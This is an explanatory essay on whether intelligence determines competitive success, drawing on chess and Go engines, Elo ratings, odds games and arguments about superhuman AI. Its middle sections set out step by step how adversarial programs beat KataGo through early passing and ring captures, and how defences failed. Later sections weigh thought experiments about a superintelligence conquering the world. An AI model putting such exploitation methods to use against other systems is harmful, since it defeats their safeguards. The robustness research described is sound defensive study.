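# Intelligence, cooperation and success in competition: the evidence from chess, Go and other games

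## What does the question mean?

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which computer programs, called engines, now beat every human who plays against them on equal terms. People who think about the future of AI disagree over what this shows. Some treat chess as a model of any contest between minds of unequal strength. Others reply that success in the world depends more on resources, trust and other people's cooperation than on intelligence, whereas chess players start with equal resources and aren't allowed help.

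Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the first view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of building superhuman AI. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe being smarter at chess as the ability to win with less. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who could give up a rook at the start and would probably still beat anyone below master level. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a May 2026 essay that power comes mostly from authority and trust. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory makes a different objection, that humans in conflict with an AI, unlike humans at a chessboard, could use every tool they have, including other AI systems.

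The two sides disagree partly about facts, and experiments can provide evidence about those. They also disagree partly because they use the words "intelligence", "cooperation" and "determines" differently.

### Intelligence

AI researchers most often quote the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They distilled it from some seventy earlier definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists the recurring features, including the agent's ability to "succeed or profit" with respect to some goal. Success is therefore part of the concept, so anyone who uses the word this way and asks whether intelligence brings success has already assumed that it does.

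The definition has some odd consequences. Patel remarks that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and Legg and Hutter observe that bacteria might rank highest if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. The Stalin objection is a little unfair, because Legg and Hutter ask how an agent does across many environments. Stalin's power belonged largely to one, the Soviet state with himself at its head, and he might have achieved very little as a clerk in a provincial post office. But even if success is averaged over many environments, the link between intelligence and success still holds by definition.

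Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar definition. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they count as intelligent anything that predicts what will happen and steers events toward a chosen outcome. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, does this on a chessboard better than any human. Some critics object that nerds do not run the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, that by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, including an orator's charisma. This is fair, since charisma is something that brains do, but it extends the word to much of what the critics had offered as the alternative to intelligence, and so would settle the dispute by definition.

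Yudkowsky raised a version of this difficulty much earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player, since he could neither guess Kasparov's moves nor tell them from a lesser grandmaster's. The natural answer, which he and Soares give for Carlsen, is that the player will win. But if we predict only the win when we call a player intelligent, we can't cite his intelligence to explain the win.

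An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute instead splits the concept of intelligence into capability and power. It defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argues that power is what matters for the effects of AI. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows how one might measure capability alone, using a test that doesn't require a system to have money, office or allies. Two systems get the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, which are then tested. The more intelligent system is the one whose proposals pass more often, with more weight on those it ranked higher.

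From here on, intelligence means skill at solving problems and choosing good actions, measured separately from the power or success it may bring. With this definition, evidence can show how closely skill and success are related, which might be hardly at all. Intelligence includes social skill, such as the ability to persuade strangers in a fair test, but not a person's office, money or the people who already trust them. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a reputation partly reflects past skill.

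Machines complicate the question further. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) denies that skill at any single task amounts to intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human who plays it well must have learned it, and we may infer a general ability to learn. We cannot infer the same of an engine, because its designers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet would reserve the word "intelligence" for the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on his proposal may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Researchers are not close to agreeing on a definition, but under any of them, an engine's skill at chess does not by itself show a general ability to learn. We can say that an engine is more intelligent than Carlsen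 *at chess*, but any broader claim needs separate evidence.

### Success and cooperation

In a game, success is the score under the rules. Outside games, success means getting what one aims for, and success in competition means getting it when rivals want it too. Success differs from power, which is a means to it. A government can have great power and still fail at most of what it attempts.

Cooperation means two or more parties acting together for gains that none could get alone. The word covers at least three rather different activities.

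- **Pooling judgement.** Three doctors study the same scan. All of them want the correct diagnosis, and the only problem is how to combine their opinions.
- **Trade and trust.** A buyer and a seller want different things, and either could cheat. Each gains from the deal only if the other keeps to it.
- **Accepted authority.** A judge gives an order and strangers carry it out. She does not bargain with them one by one, and they need not share her aims; they accept the office.

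Evidence about one of these may be only weak evidence about the others. If a crowd of amateurs outplays a champion by voting on its moves, the result shows that pooling can work, but not whether the crowd could have kept a bargain or followed a leader. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the case where everyone shares one goal a "particularly easy" one that avoids the harder problems. The critics' argument about power, however, depends mostly on authority, which few board games contain.

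Cooperation depends partly on intelligence, because it takes skill to judge whom to trust or to draft a treaty that both sides will keep. We can still ask how much an agent with such skill can achieve when nobody has reason to trust it, and how much a person of ordinary skill can achieve with trust and authority.

### "Determines"

Someone who says that intelligence determines success may mean that nobody succeeds without it. Or they may mean that differences in intelligence account for differences in success among a group of competitors, or that a little more intelligence would add more to a competitor's success than a little more of anything else.

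No café in a small town can open without running water, but every café has it, so water cannot explain why one takes twice as much money as another. Location might explain the difference, if the cafés beside the station do well and the ones in the back streets do not. But an owner who is already beside the station may have such a long queue at noon that customers walk away. More water would not help her and no better site exists, so she needs another worker behind the counter. It can therefore be true at once that water is necessary, that location explains the differences between cafés, and that extra staff would help this owner most.

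The same goes for intelligence. *Beyond Smart* (Graham, 2021) calls being very smart a "necessary precondition" for having Einstein's ideas, though not the same thing as having them. This claim about necessity could be true even if intelligence explained almost none of the difference between physicists. How much a factor explains also depends on whom one compares. Intelligence may explain little of the difference among heads of government, who are all human and mostly rather able, but it explains nearly all of the difference between humans and mice. Yudkowsky and Soares have the wide comparison in mind and their critics usually have the narrow one, so each side can be right about the comparison it is making.

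Luuk offers a formula that allows some of this to be worked out:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge relevant to the task, and *C* is control, meaning the actions that an agent's permissions, tools and access allow it to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. If *C* is zero, the whole sum is zero, so control is necessary. Intelligence is not necessary, because when *I* is zero the sum is still *KC* + *C*. An example is an unintelligent official who has a good manual (knowledge) and the right keys (control).

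The marginal effect of an input is how fast the sum grows as that input rises and the other two stay fixed. The rate is KC for intelligence, C(1 + I) for knowledge, and 1 + K + IK for control. With all three inputs at one half, the rates are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75, so a small increase in control raises the sum seven times as much as an equal increase in intelligence. This result follows from the shape of the formula, though it may sound like a victory for the critics. KC can never exceed K, and 1 + K + IK always does, so control has a larger marginal effect than intelligence whatever the values. Luuk presents the formula as a schematic decomposition and supports it with plausibility arguments; he did not fit it to data. The formula also treats the three inputs as separate endowments at a single point in time, which leaves out the possibility that intelligence will acquire knowledge and control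 over time, as people who fear superhuman AI expect.

The remaining sense, explaining differences, requires knowing how much the competitors actually differ in each input, which no formula of this kind can supply. The rules of chess give both players the same starting army and the same legal moves, so the players do not differ in control, and the result depends on skill and learned knowledge of the game. One should therefore expect the better player to win at chess, but it would be rash to expect the same wherever the armies are unequal.

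### Kinds of game

Besides having equal armies, chess and Go are set apart by being *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In chess, the winner gets one point and the loser none, or each gets half a point for a draw. The players can't increase the total, so neither has anything to offer the other.

In a *general-sum* game the players' total can vary. Suppose two traders agree to swap goods by post, and each parcel is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other trader. If both send their parcels, each ends with 3. If neither does, each keeps 1. If one sends and the other cheats, the cheat ends with 4 and the honest trader with nothing. The totals are 6, 2 and 4. Whatever the other does, a trader gets more by cheating (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). So two traders who each reason correctly about their own best move in a single exchange end with 1 each, while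 two who can trust each other end with 3 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Reasoning better about the single move would not help the first pair, but a contract or a reputation to lose might.

Most kinds of game leave some room for cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues cite a standard catalogue of simple games, the vast majority of which involve either pure common interest or mixed motives, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Using a rough count of keywords in research papers, they also found that work on machine learning had focused heavily on conflict, especially two-player zero-sum games. The catalogue doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs in real life. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* asserts that most real interactions are mixed-motive, which is plausible but based on judgement rather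 than a count of interactions.

Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess and Go are games of *perfect information*, in which both players can see the whole position. Poker is a game of *hidden information*, in which players can't see each other's cards and have to reason about what the others know and whether they are bluffing. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". One reason they are unusual is that the whole board is visible in games like chess and Go.

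Finally, games differ in how much chance affects the result. Backgammon players see everything but roll dice, so a novice will sometimes beat an expert. The more luck a game involves, the more games it takes for a given difference in skill to show. Chess and Go have no dice, hidden cards, partners or unequal forces. This makes them excellent for measuring skill but unrepresentative of the contests people face elsewhere.

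### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Take d = 100. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. At d = 400 it is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and at d = 700 about 1/1.018, or 0.98. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

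The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a printed table instead of the formula. The current table (FIDE 2023) gives the stronger player a slightly higher expected score than the formula does when the rating difference is large, because it is based on Elo's original assumption that a player's form follows a normal distribution.

| Rating difference | Formula | FIDE table | Ratio of expected scores |
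|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 10 to 1 |
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 56 to 1 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who expects 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half and draw half. According to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, even a favourite rated 500 or 600 points higher should expect to give up about one draw in ten or twenty games.

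Ratings are calculated entirely from results, so they measure success at the game, and skill has to be inferred from them. They are valid only within a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through common opponents, and humans and engines mostly play in separate pools. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts the engine Stockfish 14 at about 3549 and Carlsen at 2853. That gap of roughly 700 points is a fair illustration of the last row of the table, but not a measurement. At still larger gaps, the formula gives numbers that nobody could check. For example, titotal, who estimates their own rating at about 1100, calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance against Carlsen, but adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

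## How do chess and Go programs beat every human, and where does their superiority end?

Chess and Go engines have to choose which lines of play to examine, and evaluate nearly all of them long before the game would end, because they cannot examine every possible position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. An engine that examined 70 million positions a second would need more than 10^39 seconds to cover them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Go has about 10^172 positions.

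### How an engine chooses a move

For decades, chess programs judged positions by rules that programmers had written by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up points for material, king safety, pawn structure and many other features, with weights that its developers had tuned. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which works through moves and replies and drops a line of play once another is provably at least as good. This approach worked very well in chess, but according to *Learning to Play*, nobody found good enough rules of thumb for Go.

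AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns the judgement instead. Its central component is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input (here the position on the board) into an output. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program picks a move:

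1. The network produces a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are good. It also produces a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that forecasts the result.
2. The program simulates a line of moves from the current position. It prefers moves that have a high probability, that have done well in earlier simulations, or that have had few simulations so far.
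3. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the forecast to the running average of every move along the line.
4. After many simulations, the program plays the move that it has simulated most often.

This procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the formula that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, uses to strike the balance in step 2. In slightly simplified form, each candidate move gets the score

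Q + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

where *Q* is the average forecast over the simulations that began with this move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *n* is the number of those simulations. *N* counts the simulations of all moves from the position together, and the constant α sets how much the program explores.

Suppose α is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations, 96 of move A and 4 of move B. Move A has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.20, while B has P = 0.1 and Q = 0.15. A scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/97, or 0.26, and B scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.35. The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the higher Q. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. The search spends most of its effort on promising moves but can still try a move with a low P.

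The network starts with random settings, so its first games are hopeless. It improves through self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. For every position in these games the program records the final result and the share of simulations that each move received. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result *z* and the forecast *v*. The second is large when the network's probabilities *p* differ from the search's shares π, and the third keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ from growing too large. Much of the improvement comes from the second term. The search chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network learns to imitate a stronger player, and the next search starts from better guesses. The programmers supply no knowledge of how to play the game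 beyond its rules.

Search makes a program much stronger than its network alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2738 on a scale where the top human was then rated 3845. With 512 simulations (which Go programmers call "visits") per move, KataGo reaches about 4500.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It worked in much the same way as the Stockfish of 2016, with a handwritten evaluation and a very fast search. Go programs took almost two decades longer to beat a top player. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of his generation, in four games out of five.

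AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. Wang and colleagues used DeepMind's published ratings to put the gap between the two programs at 761 points, which gives the stronger one an expected score of nearly 99% under the Elo formula.

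AlphaZero extended the method to other games. DeepMind trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost the same settings. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games, and one chip would have needed more than two years. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

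Stockfish and AlphaZero ran on different hardware, so their match was not a clean comparison of the two methods. Their search speeds are more informative. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. AlphaZero could do without almost all of that calculation because it was better at selecting which lines to examine. Stockfish's developers have since added a neural network while keeping the fast search, and Stockfish is again the strongest chess engine in most tests.

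### How small errors add up

CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against one another, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May 2026 blitz list. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, rates the fifth-best engine in his own tests at 3722 and the tenth-best at 3641. The latter is nearly 800 points above Carlsen's 2853, though the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Ratings are hard to compare even between engine lists. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 on the list reproduced in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026).

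A player can build a rating lead of several hundred points without brilliant moves. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. This result already assumes the best moves, so a player's own move can only preserve it or make it worse for them. A player can therefore win from a drawn position only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Suppose a game starts from a drawn position and lasts 40 moves. One player is perfect, and on each move the other has the same small chance *e* of making a losing mistake. The weaker player holds the draw with probability (1 − e)^40. The last column of the table converts the perfect player's average score into an Elo difference.

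| Chance of a losing mistake per move | Weaker player holds the draw | Perfect player's score | Apparent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.99 | 851 |
| 1 in 20 | 13% | 0.94 | 465 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 0.67 | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.52 | 14 |

A player who avoids a losing mistake on 19 moves out of 20 would lose about 87 games in 100, if each game required 40 moves from that player and mistakes were equally likely on every move. This model is crude, because real mistakes cluster in difficult positions, and a strong opponent can make them more likely by steering the game towards such positions. In Go, players count territory at the end, so losses of a point or two also add up over a game that often runs past 200 moves. White usually receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point, so a small deficit cannot end in a draw.

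### The ceiling

The last row of the table shows why greater skill eventually stops producing more wins. An opponent who makes a losing mistake once in a thousand moves loses only about 4 games in 100 to a perfect player. Nobody can do better than that against this opponent by becoming more intelligent, because there are no other mistakes to exploit. *Headroom* is the distance between current performance at a task and the best performance possible.

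Two careful children who have learned noughts and crosses properly will draw every game, and the most powerful computer could do no better than draw against either of them. Checkers is far harder, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta completed a computer proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a program that follows their solution cannot lose to anyone.

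Nobody has solved chess. Silver and colleagues note the common belief that perfect play leads to a draw, and games between the best engines fit this belief. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%.

Because so many draws make for a poor contest, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known tournament for engines, starts its games from openings that favour one side. Each pair of engines plays an opening twice, swapping sides to keep the match fair. Even so, 81 of the 100 games were drawn in each of the finals of seasons 14 and 16, both held in 2019.

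In season 29, which finished in April 2026, Stockfish met a newcomer called Reckless in the final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the score as 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Draws have become less common since 2019, probably because the openings are more lopsided, since the engines have been getting stronger and should make fewer mistakes.

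The openings have to be chosen quite precisely. Two excellent engines draw both games of a pair if the opening is balanced, and each wins once with the better side if it is hopelessly unbalanced, so the pair ends 1–1 either way. The stronger engine can win the pair only if the opening is close to the border between a draw and a win, so that it can win with the better side and still draw with the worse one. This makes Stockfish's 23 losses less surprising, since most presumably came from the worse side of an opening.

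A score of 59% corresponds to a rating gap of about 63 points, but that gap depends partly on the organisers' openings. In Schröder's 3,000 games between Stockfish and a development version of Reckless, 69% were draws and the gap was about 48 points. The order just below Stockfish is also unsettled. Leela Chess Zero missed the final but scored 50% against Stockfish in an earlier stage of the same season, although over only a few games (Uski, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

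Humans still lose to engines because they make plenty of mistakes that an engine can exploit. Because of the ceiling, an engine stronger than Stockfish may gain very little against it from the normal starting position. Its extra skill could still show in an odds game, where the stronger side starts with pieces missing.

Go engines do not seem to be near such a limit. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that an early KataGo network gains about 834 rating points when its search rises from 1,600 to 80,000 visits per move. A program that already played almost perfectly at 1,600 visits could not have gained so much from fifty times as much search. A plateau in chess therefore does not imply one in Go.

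### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo fails in a different way when an opponent sets out to exploit it. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to do this. It had what they call grey-box access, meaning it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not inspect the numbers inside. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats.

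The attacker trained much as KataGo had, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas an ordinary engine would have assumed strong replies. This is *opponent modelling*, choosing moves by predicting the errors of a particular opponent. A beginner would have lost every game to the finished KataGo and learned slowly, so the attacker first played early versions from KataGo's training. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and finally to the full program with more and more search.

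The first successful attack got KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Under the computer rules in use, that area did not count for KataGo until it had removed the stones. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed too early in 247, typically while forecasting a win by more than 130 points.

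KataGo lost under the rules it had trained with, though one could call this a technicality, because human players would agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting. The researchers easily blocked the trick by stopping KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the amended KataGo, and the new attacker found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attack goes roughly as follows:

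1. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and lures KataGo into surrounding it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Until the attacker played move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring of stones with straightforward moves that a human with a few months' experience might find. In games of this kind, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

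More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search each with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

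The attacker played over 2,300 games on a public server and settled at about the level of a novice. A novice on the research team also beat it. A novice can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because each player has a single rating and, under Elo's assumptions, the higher-rated player should always win more often. The estimates of KataGo's strength given above rely on the same assumptions, so they predict its results reasonably well against ordinary opponents but very poorly against the attacker.

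People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer assistance. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used ring attacks against several more leading Go engines.

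David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network often misjudges groups that form a ring, which are rare in normal games. Self-play would explain why training did not correct the fault. If neither copy of the program tries to capture rings, the games contain few examples of a ring in danger, and neither copy loses because of a wrong evaluation. In theory, idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's actual training did not produce one.

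### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits per move won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as before. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

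Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They retested KataGo after it had practised on ring positions for much longer. They trained another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to stop it. They also built a new Go engine on a different kind of network. New attackers beat all three, as the table shows. Its last column compares the computation spent on the attacker with that spent on its target, where the paper's main text gives a figure.

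| Defence | Target's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | not given |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% | not given |

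The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that did not involve rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. A group of the attacker's stones that had been as good as captured then survived. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

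After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but not new ones. The new attackers still captured rings, with barely noticeable differences (to a human) in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the attacks it had seen, but not the general idea behind them. The defence still had some value, since the attacker that won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

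Tseng and colleagues built the new engine to test whether KataGo's convolutional network explains the flaw. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails when the group is a large ring. The new engine instead uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it was just as vulnerable to ring attacks as KataGo. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the sole cause. Self-play is now the main suspected cause, although the weakness could also lie in neural networks more generally.

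Repair may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one player. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program plays badly and does not need to train an opponent first. If something similar worked in Go, collecting new attacks could take much less compute. It is not known how well KataGo's current networks would stand up to a new attacker, since the latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024.

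### Is KataGo still superhuman?

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the research, said that his team had begun to say "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Both answers fit the usual meaning of "superhuman", which is reliably stronger than the best human at a stated task, under stated conditions. KataGo meets that standard against people who are trying to play good Go, but it did not meet it against Pelrine, who was trying to capture a ring of its stones.

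KataGo's failure shows that a program can be very strong on average and still be fragile. Its record against professionals did not reveal that it would misjudge a position a beginner could handle, and making it stronger did not remove the fault. Such a fault should have been easy to avoid in Go, because the rules are fixed, the opponent has few kinds of move available, and every practice game was against an opponent trying to win.

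Humans beat KataGo only after learning how from another program. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses. The program that found the weaknesses played about a million games and used 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, or roughly six years of work for a single graphics processor. An earlier version was already winning 94% of its games after about half that computation, which is still far beyond what a person could do by trial and error.

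These conclusions are compatible, because one concerns whether weaknesses exist and the other how hard they are to find. The difficulty of finding a weakness protects the stronger player less than it may seem to, because someone has to find it only once. The method can then spread to people who could never have found it themselves. Pelrine needed no computer during his games, and online players later found ring positions of their own.

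The attack depended on some favourable conditions. The researchers could copy KataGo, query the copy as often as they liked, and rehearse against it until they won. KataGo also didn't learn from its losses, so they could repeat the trick in game after game, whereas a human professional who had lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game. A weaker player would have a much harder time finding such a weakness in an opponent who keeps learning, or who can't be copied and practised against, and might get to use it only once.

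## How large a handicap can the stronger player overcome?

A weaker player who cannot find a flaw in a stronger opponent may still win by starting with more material. Chess players have long given odds to children and beginners so that both sides can enjoy the game. Odds games also let us measure a gap in strength by how much material it takes to make up for it.

### An amateur against Stockfish

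In 2023, titotal used odds games to test whether intelligence could overcome a disadvantage in resources. titotal played against Stockfish 14 at its strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, which gave the engine about a second per move. With equal armies, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated about 1100 would win one in 1.3 million games against it. The table shows the results when Stockfish started with pieces missing. It uses the standard piece values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so a full army, excluding the king, totals 39.

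| Stockfish's missing pieces | Material, titotal v Stockfish | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 v 30 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 v 33 | about 50% |
| Rook | 39 v 34 | about 2% |
| Knight | 39 v 36 | 0% |

These rates are rough. titotal played ten games at queen odds and only a few at knight odds, and needed about fifty at rook odds to win one.

titotal's strategy was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, titotal began with 30% more material than Stockfish. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The same strategy worked badly at rook odds. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal had to survive the opening and middlegame on nearly equal terms, and had usually lost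 most of the advantage by the time the extra rook came into play.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, with an extra queen. The general conclusion was that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome.

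Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, argues along similar lines in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than humans at every problem humans work on, and has it play chess with only a king and pawns. Even a casual player would beat it by trading piece for piece. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies in real time, he thinks great human players would consistently beat the AI if it had to start 30 seconds late. In his last game, "Conquer the World", a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth, and he argues that no strategy reliably wins.

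Hoel offers thought experiments and did not run any of these contests. He is surely right that some positions are hopeless, but a position that is lost against perfect play can still be won against a person. A player who starts a knight down, let alone a queen down, should lose to correct play, so by that standard an engine giving odds never has a path to victory. Whether it wins depends on how many mistakes its opponent makes and how good the engine is at provoking them. A king and eight pawns probably aren't enough against anyone who knows the game, but we can't infer from that what would happen when only a queen is missing.

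### Engines that play the opponent

Critics of titotal's experiment later objected that it had tested the wrong engine. Stockfish's developers built it for games in which both sides start with the same pieces. It also looks for the move that holds up best against the strongest replies, which may not be the move most likely to confuse a player rated 1100. titotal had partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that a particular opponent would miss.

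Modelling the opponent can win more than safe play, but it also makes a player exploitable, as *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains using rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses among the three options at random, with equal probability, will break even in the long run against anybody. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, a player who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But that player loses every round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

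The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, have applied opponent modelling to odds chess in three steps.

Leela's network forecasts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In July 2023 the developers added a "contempt" setting, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), that adjusts these forecasts for the two players' ratings. For knight odds they suggested setting the program's rating advantage to 250 points. This steers the search towards sharper positions, in which a weaker player has more chances to make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, likens it to asking the program for openings that maximise the winning chances against an opponent rated 400 points lower.

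Contempt worked fairly well with a missing knight but poorly with missing bishops. The network had been trained on games that started with all the pieces on the board. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), it seemed to evaluate positions as though the bishops were still there and to neglect the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence.

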